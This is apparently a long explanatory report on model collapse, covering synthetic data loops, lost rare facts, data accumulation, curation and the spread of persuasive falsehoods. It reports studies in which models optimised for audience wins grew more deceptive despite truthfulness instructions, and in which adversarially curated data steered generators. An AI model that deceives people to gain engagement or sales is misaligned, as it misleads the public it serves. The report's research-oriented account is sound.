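With 100 reviews per round, about 37% of the variance (0.99¹⁰⁰) remains after 100 rounds. By then, the most hostile and most enthusiastic reviews have mostly disappeared, even though nobody removed them.

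Statisticians correct this bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n, which keeps the expected variance at σ² forever. However, Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any actual run still tends to zero, as did Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*.

The two statements are compatible because the errors multiply. Suppose that each round multiplied the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The average multiplier would be 1, but one round of each kind would leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the variance. With 100 reviews per round and the corrected estimate, a typical run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. The average stays at 100% only because the variance grows several times larger in a few runs. Without the correction, a typical run keeps about 13%.

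*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the typical run matters more than the average. A developer can't afford to train many separate chains of language models and average them, so users would get the result of a single chain.

The mean also drifts, because each round shifts it by a small random amount. With the corrected estimate, its average squared distance from the original mean after k rounds of n reviews is kσ²/n. After 100 rounds of 100 reviews, the square root of this is one original standard deviation. In any one run the drift eventually stops, because a distribution with almost no spread produces samples that barely differ. The last model writes nearly identical reviews, and their shared opinion may be some way from the original average.

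Both processes are slow when samples are large. Suresh and colleagues found that the time for the spread to disappear grows roughly in proportion to n, the number of reviews per round, so a thousand times as many reviews would delay collapse about a thousandfold.

### Nine generations of a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested the loop by first fine-tuning OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write 64 more tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process through the ninth generation, in five separate runs.

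The researchers measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A perplexity of 34 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

OPT-125M had a perplexity of 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. The paper describes the loss from training on generated text as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which would put later models at roughly 54 to 62. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, interpret a graph in the preprint as showing a plateau 12.5% to 50% above the first model, or about 38 to 51. These ranges don't overlap, but both are far below 115, so the later models had learned a good deal about predicting Wikipedia text from generated text.

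In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance fell only slightly. That version used ten passes through the data instead of five, so the retained articles may not explain the whole difference in performance.

Later models generated more sequences to which the first model assigned a high probability, as expected when rare text is lost. But they also generated some sequences that the first model would almost never have produced. For instance, each generation was given a passage on the architecture of English church towers, and the ninth-generation model responded with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

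The researchers tested whether repetition was causing the decline by penalising the models for repeating themselves. Perplexity doubled compared with the original experiment, because the models chose worse continuations to avoid repeats.

The researchers generated text by beam search, which probably made the collapse faster. Beam search keeps only the few most probable continuations at each step, so it removes unusual wording even before sampling error does. Every continuation followed a block of real Wikipedia text, and every generation started from a model already trained on a large human corpus, both of which probably limited the damage.

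Later work suggests that a software setting caused some of the fastest collapses. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) ran similar loops with eight models of one to four billion parameters. A number called a seed determines the random draws that text generators use to choose words. In a popular program for running models, a single seed can give every request in a batch the same draws, and reusing the seed repeats those draws in every generation. Phrases that the draws happened to favour entered the training data, became more probable, and were selected again by a larger margin in the next round.

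When every request used the same random seed, the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output of seven models fell to between 4.5% and 38% by the third generation. In some runs, a single phrase appeared in almost every text. When each request had its own seed, the share stayed at 98% or more for all seven. Even with separate seeds, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent while their wording remained varied. Reusing a seed probably doesn't explain the results from Shumailov and colleagues, because ordinary beam search makes no random draws.

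### Three kinds of loop

Alemohammad and colleagues studied image generators, training every model from scratch instead of fine-tuning it. They used 70,000 photographs of faces for one series of models and 60,000 handwritten digits for another. The researchers measured quality as the share of generated images that closely resembled real ones, and diversity as the share of real images that fell within the range the model could generate. They called the decline in quality or diversity Model Autophagy Disorder, or MAD, by analogy with mad cow disease.

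They compared three loops:

| Loop | Training data for each new model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only images from earlier models | Quality or diversity falls from one generation to the next |
| Synthetic augmentation | The same real images each time, plus generated ones | The same decline, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real images each time, plus generated ones | No continuing decline if there are enough new real images |

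In the fully synthetic loop, faint cross-hatching on the generated faces grew stronger with each generation, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. These results come from unbiased sampling, in which a model generates each kind of image as often as it has learned to. Most people who publish AI images instead pick the best-looking results or use settings that keep the model close to its most typical output.

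When the researchers imitated this practice, the digits stayed legible but lost diversity even faster, until they were nearly identical. A person who looked at a few of them would have seen no problem. Chatbots have comparable settings that favour probable words, so a collapsing text model might also produce good sentences while the range of subjects it can write about narrows.

In the fresh-data loop, the models' quality settled at a level that depended on the amounts of real and generated data but not on the quality of the first model. Small amounts of generated data even improved the results, because they carried information from real images that earlier models were trained on.

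The researchers describe the fully synthetic loop as a worst case. Their synthetic augmentation loop is closer to practice, but its stock of real images never grows, whereas people keep adding pages to the web. The fresh-data loop is closest to web training, but the researchers tested it only on digits and mathematical distributions, with the amounts of real and generated data fixed in advance.

### When more data stops helping

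Developers rely on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's errors fall as its training data grow. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) worked out in *A Tale of Tails* how lost tails would change these laws.

They start from the observation that the frequencies of words, and perhaps of facts and skills, follow a power law. If items are ranked from the most to the least common, the item at rank i has a probability proportional to i^(−β), with β greater than 1. Their simplest learner memorises every item it encounters and fails on all others. After T examples it has usually encountered the items whose probability is above about 1/T, which means those down to a rank of about T^(1/β). Its error is the total probability of everything rarer:

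error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β))

With β = 1.5 the error is proportional to T^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves it.

Now suppose the examples come from a model that never produces anything beyond rank k. The learner can't pick up those items however many examples it receives, and the formula gains a second term:

error ≈ T^(−(1 − 1/β)) + k^(−(β − 1))

The new term doesn't contain T, so more data can't reduce it. If β is 1.5 and the generating model stops at rank 10,000, this term is about 1% (ignoring constants), and the learner's error gets close to that level after roughly a million examples. A thousand times more human text would cut the error to about 0.1%, while a thousand times more text from the same model would leave it near 1%.

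The cut-off at rank k has several possible causes. The generating model's training data were finite and lacked the rarest items. Many chatbots also choose each token only from the most probable candidates, such as those that together account for 90% of the probability. A low temperature, another common setting, makes probable tokens even more probable. This thins the tail without cutting it off, so errors still fall with more data, but more slowly.

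Dohmatob and colleagues estimate that when each model in a chain trains on the same amount of text, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. For the learner that memorises, this estimate is better read as an upper limit. The formulas from Suresh and colleagues imply that ten rounds of copying lose about as many items as cutting the original sample to a sixth of its size. With β = 1.5, the error would less than double.

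The theory also fitted two experiments with neural networks. In the first, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 2.2 million passages from Wikipedia, each 128 tokens long, and had it rewrite the last 32 tokens of each. A model trained on the rewritten endings improved less with additional data than one trained on the originals, and text from the second generation was far less useful than text from the first.

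The other experiment used networks trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare in random pairs. About 0.6% of pairs have a greatest common divisor of 10, and only 0.006% have one of 100. A network trained on correct answers learned new divisors in sudden bursts during training. A network trained only on another network's answers stopped improving and never learned some of the rarer divisors.

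The theory's main simplification is that its learner can't generalise. A large language model can sometimes work out a fact it has rarely or never read, just as a person who understands division can find a divisor that never came up in class. Generalising helps less with arbitrary facts, such as the date of a minor battle, which nobody can derive from other facts. The researchers also analysed learners with limited memory and learners that predict each token from the one before it, and found the same loss of scaling.

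### How far real training is from the loop

The simplest loops in all three studies replace all the training data in every generation. Schaeffer and colleagues call this highly unrealistic, since developers don't delete existing web data after training a model. Real corpora, such as Olmo 3's, still include text from before ChatGPT. Keeping some human text changes the results considerably, as the version with 10% of the original articles suggests.

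Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the word "collapse". They found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any increase in error to the complete loss of variety. They say the OPT-125M experiment showed no collapse by three of these definitions, including the disappearance of the tail. They count it as collapse only because later models wrote text that the first model never would have. Their judgement on the tail is debatable, because the shift towards more probable text is what early collapse should produce.

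Their argument about time is stronger. In a loop like the one with the case notes, the number of rounds before only one item is left grows in proportion to the sample size and the variety of the original data. They calculate that, for a corpus as large as the public web, people could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

The rarest items don't have that protection. An item's chance of surviving depends on how many times it appears, not on the size of the corpus. If each model trained only on a same-sized sample of the previous model's text, a fact that appears once in a trillion-token corpus would have about a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, about the same as the disease that appears once in 1,000 case notes. Schaeffer and colleagues also expect some of the tail to be lost, although they say nobody knows how much or how quickly.

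### How lost truths turn into errors

A model that has lost a fact usually still answers questions about it. A diagnostic model that had never encountered the rare disease would attribute its symptoms to a more common one, even if every note in its training data were accurate. Dohmatob and colleagues observed a similar bias towards incorrect answers in the data generated in their arithmetic experiment. The next model in the chain then learns those answers as if they were correct.

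The church-tower example contains errors of this kind. The first model trained on generated text mentioned a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, which nobody had planted in the data. Collapse isn't the only possible cause, because OPT-125M is a weak model, and even the version trained on real articles described an 18th-century church that dated from the late 19th century.

Average scores can hide these losses. If only one of a test's 1,000 questions concerns the rare disease, a model that gets it wrong loses just a tenth of a percentage point, but a person with the disease gets a wrong answer every time they ask about it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups. Fluent writing can hide the losses too. *SynthSentry* (2026), a survey of later research on collapse, describes how language models that train on generated text can stay fluent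 while becoming less accurate.

Developers could find and delete the invented basilica by searching the corpus for false claims, but they would have to compare the corpus with an older one, or with a list of what it should contain, to find the missing disease.

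## Whether models collapse when human text stays in the mix

Early experiments on model collapse mostly discarded the old data in every round, but developers keep their old data and add to it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, checked this practice against published descriptions of the Llama, GPT and Phi models. Successive Phi models, for instance, reused the same collections of code and programming questions and added filtered web pages. Keeping the old data greatly slows or stops the decline, though it protects average performance better than it protects rare facts.

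### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two practices in a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose a model learns to predict review scores from d features, such as price and location, using data on T restaurants. The real scores include random noise with variance σ². The model then generates new scores for the same restaurants, with fresh noise of the same size, and the next model learns from those. The first model's expected error (the average squared gap between its predictions and the true pattern) is

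E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each model trains only on the latest scores, every round adds the same amount of error, and the nth model's error is n × E₁. If the old scores stay in the data, those from round i make up only 1/i of the total when they arrive. Their noise shifts the next model by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much squared error:

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E₁ × π²/6

The tenth model therefore has 10 times the first model's error under replacement, but only about 1.55 times under accumulation. With accumulation, the error never exceeds 1.645 times the first model's, even though nobody adds new human data and the original scores' share of the training data shrinks towards zero.

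The larger dataset is only part of the reason. If each model trained on an equally large dataset containing only the latest model's scores, the tenth model's error would be 2.93 times the first's and would keep growing slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on short children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, the models became worse at predicting the original stories, and one later model used the made-up word "possibilitant". When the earlier stories stayed in the training data, performance held steady or improved. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, even when humans didn't write it.

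In a similar test on photographs of faces, errors rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the image generator seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) solved the case where a bell curve is fitted repeatedly, as with the restaurant reviews in the previous section. With 100 reviews per round and no old data, a typical run retained about 36% of its variance after 100 rounds. If the old reviews are kept, the expected variance settles at about 98.4% of the original, and the average review drifts by about an eighth of a standard deviation instead of a whole one.

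### A fixed training budget

A developer may be unable to train on all the data that accumulates. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a third arrangement, in which all the data stay available but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Across five tasks, including pretraining small language models, errors were higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and they usually levelled off. Vu and colleagues consider this arrangement the closest to what developers do.

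| What each new model trains on | Regression error of the tenth model (first model = 1) | If the loop continues |
|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's data | 10 | Grows in proportion to the number of models |
| Only the latest model's data, but more each time | 2.93 | Keeps growing, more and more slowly |
| All data so far | 1.55 | Never passes 1.645 |
| A fixed-size sample of all data so far | Between 1.55 and 10 | Usually levels off |

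A fixed-size sample can still leave out a rare fact. Suppose one original case note mentions a rare disease, no model has written about it since, and the collection has grown to ten times its original size. A sample as large as the original collection has a 10% chance of including the note. But the note stays in the collection, so a later model could still learn about the disease, which it couldn't do if new data had replaced the old.

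### How a small synthetic share can stop progress

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about mixed data. They also studied regression, but asked what happens as a single dataset grows while the synthetic share stays the same. If a dataset has n examples, of which a share p is synthetic, the error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

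Here c² is the average squared gap between the true answers and those in the synthetic data. Only the first term shrinks as the dataset grows, as in the formula for lost tails in the previous section.

Suppose that σ² and c² are both 1, there are 100 features, and 10% of the data is synthetic. The error is 0.02 with 10,000 examples and 0.0101 with a million, so a hundred times more data only roughly halves it. With purely real data, the error would fall a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001.

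The harm falls quickly as the synthetic share falls, because the formula squares the share. At 1%, the floor is 0.0001, which would hardly matter until the dataset reached about a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues give 1% as an example of a harmful share, and *Context Collapse* (2026) cites their result as 0.1%, but neither figure is a threshold, because any constant share sets a floor.

Experiments partly support the theory. On images of handwritten digits, progress slowed and then stopped as the synthetic share rose. With a small language model trained on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed improvement. Dohmatob and colleagues predicted that improvement would eventually stop, but they did not observe this.

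### Why the two results differ

The two results differ because they are based on different assumptions about models' mistakes. In the loop that Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, mistakes come only from random noise. They vary from round to round and shrink as the datasets grow, so ten times more data per round would cut every model's error by about a factor of ten. Dohmatob and colleagues assume a flaw that stays the same however much data the developer collects.

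Chatbot text on the web probably contains both random errors and shared ones. If some chatbots date a battle slightly too early and others slightly too late, the errors partly cancel out. If they all omit the same rare disease or repeat the same misconception, adding more of their text won't correct the problem. Better chatbots will make fewer such mistakes, but a developer who keeps all the old pages also keeps the mistakes that chatbots made in 2023.

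The flaw doesn't have to come from AI, because Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data that differ in distribution from the real data. If people believe that a freezer can restore a crashed bicycle helmet, the pages they write can keep a model's error from falling below a certain level in the same way.

### One graph, two verdicts

Researchers also disagree about what counts as collapse. In the regression loop with accumulated data, error rises by up to 64.5% but does not grow without limit. This is collapse if any increase in error counts, but not if the error must grow indefinitely. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general definition.

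Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dispute over whether one result counts as collapse. In face-image experiments where Alemohammad's team kept the original photographs in the training data, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad's team called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

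The definition of collapse can also lead readers to mistake the cause of a failure. Schaeffer and colleagues show that when a bell curve is refitted each generation and new data replaces the old, the drift of the average alone makes the overall error grow without limit. A reader who knows collapse as the loss of rare items could easily blame the growing error on that loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues' forecast also depends on how collapse is defined. They expect models to lose some rare material, but they don't expect a catastrophic rise in average error as long as real data stay in the mix. They also think the benefit of additional data may change in ways nobody can yet predict.

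### A steady supply of new human text

In the regression loop, people stop producing data after the first round, but on the real web they keep writing. Several studies from 2026 include this continued human writing.

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, analysed a simple language model that learns how often each word follows a given context. In each round it trains on a new dataset, with a share a of human text and the rest from the previous model. If the datasets are large and all the same size, the error eventually settles at

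(first model's error) / [1 − (1 − a)²]

If a quarter of each new dataset is AI-written, close to the estimated share in the latest Common Crawl snapshot, the error settles about 7% above the first model's. If half is AI-written, it settles 33% above, and at 90% it is more than five times the first model's error. When the datasets stay the same size, no later model can do better on average than the first. But if they keep growing and the human share doesn't fall towards zero, the error tends to zero.

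*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* covers a much wider range of models and assumes that developers keep all the old data. Suppose that with human data alone, the error after t rounds would shrink in proportion to t^(−r). With a human share a in each round's new data, the paper guarantees a pace of at least

t^(−min(r, a))

apart from a small correction when r and a are equal. For many simple problems r is one half, so AI text costs little until it makes up more than half of the new data. If it makes up three-quarters, the guaranteed pace falls to t^(−1/4), and halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds instead of four. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, found the same turning point at one half, and the same pace beyond it, for the task of estimating an average.

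Amin and colleagues also show that accumulating data without new human data is worse than stopping after the first round. An estimate that weights all the accumulated data equally ends up with 1.645 times the original squared error, while one that uses only the first round's human data keeps the original error. Accumulation stops the error from growing without limit in that case, but the synthetic data add nothing useful.

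In these results, human text protects a model only from the errors of earlier models. If the human text has a constant slant, the model converges on the slanted version as fast as it would otherwise have converged on the truth. State-coordinated media would have this effect in a language where they shape much of what people write.

### When the usual way of learning gets stuck

The guarantees assume that models reproduce the full range of answers in their data. Amin and colleagues also studied models that choose a single answer for each case. The standard way to train such a model is to pick the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. With ordinary data, this method eventually finds the right rule. The researchers proved that it can stop improving once more than half of the labels come from earlier models, even if every round adds new human data.

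Suppose, for example, that the first model was trained without any cases of a rare disease and always diagnoses a common one instead. In each later round, doctors correctly diagnose 40% of the new cases of the rare disease, and the latest model diagnoses the other 60%. Most of the diagnoses in the new data are then wrong, so a model trained to match them as often as possible repeats the error. The same thing happens in the next round, no matter how much data is added.

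A model that gave each diagnosis as often as it appeared in the latest data would gradually correct its error. Its share of wrong diagnoses would fall from 100% to 60%, then to 36% and 22%, as doctors kept adding correct diagnoses to the data. Chatbots are somewhere between these two cases, because common settings make them favour the most probable answer without always choosing it. The more strongly a chatbot favours that answer, the more likely its text is to preserve an error that human writers are trying to correct.

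Amin and colleagues also proved that other learning methods, which can take the earlier models' answers into account, would succeed no matter how contaminated the data were. The proof does not account for how much computation these methods would need, so it shows that learning from such data is possible in principle but does not provide a practical method for language models.

### Many models on one web

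AI-generated text on the web comes from many models, so a new model trains on output from competing models as well as from its predecessors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network in which each link carries one model's output into another's training data. The paper defines collapse as doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data.

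Whether a model collapses depends on where its sources get their information. A model that trains only on its own output collapses. A model that trains on both human text and the collapsing model's output also collapses, because it keeps taking in the other model's growing errors. But a model can train entirely on AI text without collapsing if the model that wrote the text learned from human sources. The amount of human text in a corpus is therefore an incomplete measure of safety. All the leading chatbots have learned from large amounts of human text, which makes the web's AI text much less dangerous than text from a model that trains only on its own output.

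Training on text from other companies' models can even restore knowledge that a model has lost. Suppose one developer has private medical records that mention the rare disease. Its chatbot helps people write web pages about the disease, and a competitor's next model learns about it from those pages. Vu and colleagues found this benefit in a mathematical analysis and in experiments with language models, but the models also became more alike on the tasks they shared. Common mistakes can spread between models in the same way.

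### Evidence from pretraining

In an early test on real web data, the FineWeb team trained small models on separate Common Crawl snapshots in 2024. Phrases typical of ChatGPT had become more common in the newest snapshots, but models trained on those snapshots did not do noticeably worse. That result is now mainly of historical interest. The growth rates that Visokay's team estimated suggest that only about 7% of Common Crawl's text pages contained AI text in early 2024, compared with 24% in August 2026.

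*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger shares. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens of ordinary web text, synthetic text or a mixture. A small chatbot produced the synthetic text, either by rephrasing web pages as polished prose or as questions and answers, or by writing new textbook chapters from keywords or outlines taken from the web. The researchers then measured how well each model predicted human text from a range of sources.

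| Training data | Result compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No better |
| One-third rephrased pages, two-thirds web text | Same performance 5 to 10 times faster with large datasets |
| Textbook chapters only | Notably worse |
| Two-thirds textbook chapters, one-third web text | Worse |
| One-third textbook chapters, two-thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

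The difference between rephrased pages and textbook chapters fits the theory. A rephrased page keeps most of the information a person put into the original, while a textbook chapter contains mainly information from the chatbot's training. AI text on the web includes both kinds. A chatbot's rewording of a news story resembles the rephrased pages, and an article generated from a one-line request is closer to the textbook chapters.

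Kang and colleagues also estimated the lowest error a model could reach on each mixture with unlimited data and model size. This limit was lower for every mixture of web and synthetic text than for web text alone, which contradicts the idea that any synthetic text must raise it. One reason may be that the chatbot had learned from far more text than the models in the experiment, so its writing could give them new information. In the language-model test of strong collapse, the generator had trained on the same stories as the model that learned from it, so it had little to add. Kazdan and colleagues similarly found that a little synthetic data helped when real data were scarce, but any amount hurt when real data were plentiful.

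Larger models didn't always produce better training text. Pages rephrased by a model with 8 billion parameters were more useful than those rephrased by one with 3 billion, but a model with 70 billion did no better than the 8-billion one and sometimes did worse.

The experiment is a limited test of web pollution. The researchers compared the mixtures with unfiltered web text, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages, which developers' filters already remove. They also chose the synthetic text deliberately, whereas a crawler collects whatever spammers and propagandists publish. The experiment covered only one round of training, so it didn't test whether small losses build up over several. Its main measure was average prediction error, which is a poor measure of how well a model learns rare facts.

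### What the progress of leading models rules out

Leading models kept improving through 2026 while AI text became more common on the web. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, the best score was 8% when Phan and colleagues published the test in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The AI share of Common Crawl's text pages roughly doubled over the same period.

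New models aren't getting worse across the board, which refutes the claim that AI text on the web has already caused general collapse. This doesn't show that the text is harmless, because developers have also improved their filters, post-training and tools, and these gains could hide a modest loss from polluted pretraining data. Today's models have also trained on a smaller share of AI text than the newest web snapshot contains.

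Models could be losing rare facts even as their benchmark scores rise, because benchmarks test so few of these facts. Live search makes such losses harder to notice, because a chatbot can look up a fact its model has lost. This works only if an accurate page about the fact is still online and the search engine finds it.

A shared slant would be even harder to detect from benchmark scores, because most benchmark questions have one accepted answer and slant mainly affects which facts a model mentions and how it describes a disputed subject. Comparing models will also reveal less if they become more alike by training on one another's text.

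## What happens when the most persuasive text is the text that gets copied

People choose which text to publish and share on the web, whereas the theory of model collapse mostly assumes that each model learns from a random sample of what earlier models wrote. Someone who asks a chatbot for a headline may look at four and publish one, and readers then share or link to the pages that convince or entertain them. Links help crawlers find a page, and a popular claim attracts reworded copies that survive the removal of duplicates. This selection can change what later models learn even when the samples are so large that almost nothing is lost by chance.

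### Picking one output in four

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when people repeatedly choose which output the next model trains on. Its example is Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users enlarge the one they like best, and the JourneyDB dataset contains only the pictures they enlarged.

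In the mathematical version, a model generates K candidates and a person picks one. Each candidate x has a reward r(x), a number for how much the person likes it. The probability of picking candidate xₖ is

e^r(xₖ) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)]

The next model trains only on the picks. If K is large, the probability of each output changes by

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r over the model's output)

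Outputs that the curators like more than average become more common in every round, and the rest become rarer. The developer doesn't need to know what the curators prefer or see the candidates they rejected, but the result is equivalent to a standard form of post-training in which developers reward a model for answers that people rate highly.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that if each model is trained only on curated outputs from the previous one, the average reward rises to the highest level available and differences in reward disappear. The final model generates only the outputs that curators rate highest, in the same relative proportions as the first model did.

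Researchers tested this kind of selection on an image generator trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. In each round it generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that a classifier recognised most strongly as planes. Over ten rounds the output collapsed to planes. In another test they favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became more and more uneven.

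Fresh data limits the drift. Picking one candidate from K can make an output at most K times as common in one round. If curated outputs make up a share s of the training data and the rest is real, it follows that no output can ever become more than

(1 − s) / (1 − sK)

times as common as it is in the real data, provided that s is below 1/K. With four candidates, the limit is 1.5 times at a curated share of 10% and four times at 20%. At 25% the guarantee disappears. It covers even the strongest preference, so a mild one may do little harm at much higher shares. When a third of the training images were curated, the ten classes stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

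Fresh data protects less well against people who select training data to mislead the model. In similar image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not stop them from steering the model.

### When persuasion decides what people copy

The reward in these equations need not reflect accuracy. If people copy what persuades them, later models should become more persuasive. Traits that tend to accompany persuasiveness should spread too, as some image classes did in the confidence test. In the experiments on political persuasion, most changes that made chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate, so false claims could spread even if no reader preferred them.

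A version of the equation with just two kinds of claim, true and false, shows how fast this could happen. All its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 10% of the claims in circulation are false, and that people and models copy a false claim 1.2 times as often as a true one. If each round's text consists entirely of copies from the round before, the false share p follows

pₜ₊₁ / (1 − pₜ₊₁) = 1.2 × pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

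If 10% of the texts are false at the start, the odds of false to true are 1 to 9, or about 0.11. If each round of copying multiplies those odds by 1.2, ten rounds multiply them by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. The odds then reach 0.69, which makes the false share 41%. With more rounds, that share would eventually approach 100%.

Now suppose that half of each round's text is fresh, written by people who looked into the matter themselves, and that 10% of their claims are false. The false share becomes

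pₜ₊₁ = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.2pₜ / (1 + 0.2pₜ)

and settles at about 12%. The table shows how the outcome changes with other assumptions, always starting from 10%.

| Copies of a false claim for each copy of a true one | No fresh text, after ten rounds | 10% fresh text, in the long run | Half fresh text, in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 5% | 9% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1.2 | 41% | 51% | 12% |
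| 2.0 | 99% | 82% | 25% |

As long as false claims are rare, copying multiplies their number each round by roughly (1 − a) × w, where a is the share of text that is fresh and w is the copying advantage. If this product is above 1, copying alone makes false claims grow, and if it is below 1, they die out unless new ones keep arriving. With an advantage of 1.2, the product equals 1 when one-sixth of the text is fresh, so 10% fresh text is too little to stop the growth and 50% is enough.

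Text counts as fresh here if it draws on independent investigation, whether a person or an AI wrote it. A chatbot's accurate summary of newly released court records therefore qualifies, but a viral claim that someone repeats without checking is just another copy. Human writing may also be becoming less independent. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that models now shape people's behaviour before anyone records it as human data, so a developer could remove all AI text and still collect data influenced by AI.

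To include this influence in the model, suppose that the false share of the fresh half moves halfway from 10% towards the share already in circulation. The overall false share then settles at 15% instead of 12%. If the fresh half fully matched what was in circulation, nothing would limit the false share, and it would again approach 100%.

Developers select text too. *The Alignment Game* (2025) describes a loop in which a model's owner chooses which outputs to train on, and the public then chooses which of the new model's outputs enter the next dataset. The two choices can reinforce each other or cancel out. In the two-claim model, a filter that removed one in six false claims each round, and no true ones, would exactly offset a copying advantage of 1.2.

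### Whether falsehood has an advantage

The table's second row matters as much as its third. If people copy false claims no more often than true ones, selection doesn't increase the share of false claims, no matter how little fresh text there is.

The best evidence that deceptive text has an advantage comes from simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win sales, votes and social media engagement from them. A 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, almost three times the original amount. These increases occurred even when the researchers instructed the models to stay truthful. But real customers and voters can discover a lie and stop trusting its author, and that risk may matter less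 in a simulation.

The evidence from people is mixed. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated a model that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative and collaborative than one that argued against it. They also reported more trust in AI afterwards. If such ratings influence which answers people publish or developers reward, text that argues for false theories gains an advantage. However, persuading people of a theory did little to make them share it, and the copying advantage depends on what people share. None of these experiments measured that advantage for text on the open web.

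### Training on popular posts

Viral social media posts have already gone through intense selection. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how such posts affect a language model trained on them. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental effects of too much trivial online content.

The researchers started with a million Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and selected those with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. As a control, they took posts of more than 100 tokens with no engagement. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. They gave four open models extra pretraining on one set or the other, followed by the same short round of post-training. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B, including two further comparisons.

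| Extra pretraining | School science questions, with written reasoning | Finding information in long texts | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| Long posts without engagement | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| Ordinary web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular posts | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

The model trained on popular posts answered without reasoning first in about three-quarters of its failures on the science questions. Even after ten times as much post-training, its science score was still 17 points below that of the model with no extra pretraining.

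But popularity explains only part of the damage. Training on ordinary web pages caused more than half of the drop in the science score, and training on random posts caused about three-quarters of the drop on long texts. The researchers' main control was a set of posts at the opposite extreme from the popular ones, which makes popularity look more harmful than a comparison with random posts does. Still, popularity had some effect of its own. When the researchers selected posts by popularity alone, ignoring length, training on popular posts led to a science score 16.6 points lower than training on unpopular ones.

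The effect also depended on the model and the training method. Qwen3 4B, the newest of the four models, scored about four points lower than its control on the science questions and less than one point lower on long texts. When the researchers trained Llama with updates a tenth as large, most of the harm disappeared, although the model also learned less from the posts. Diluting the popular posts also helped: with 20% popular posts and 80% control posts, Llama's scores were within a point of those with control posts alone. In the full collection, only 2.8% of posts had passed the popularity threshold.

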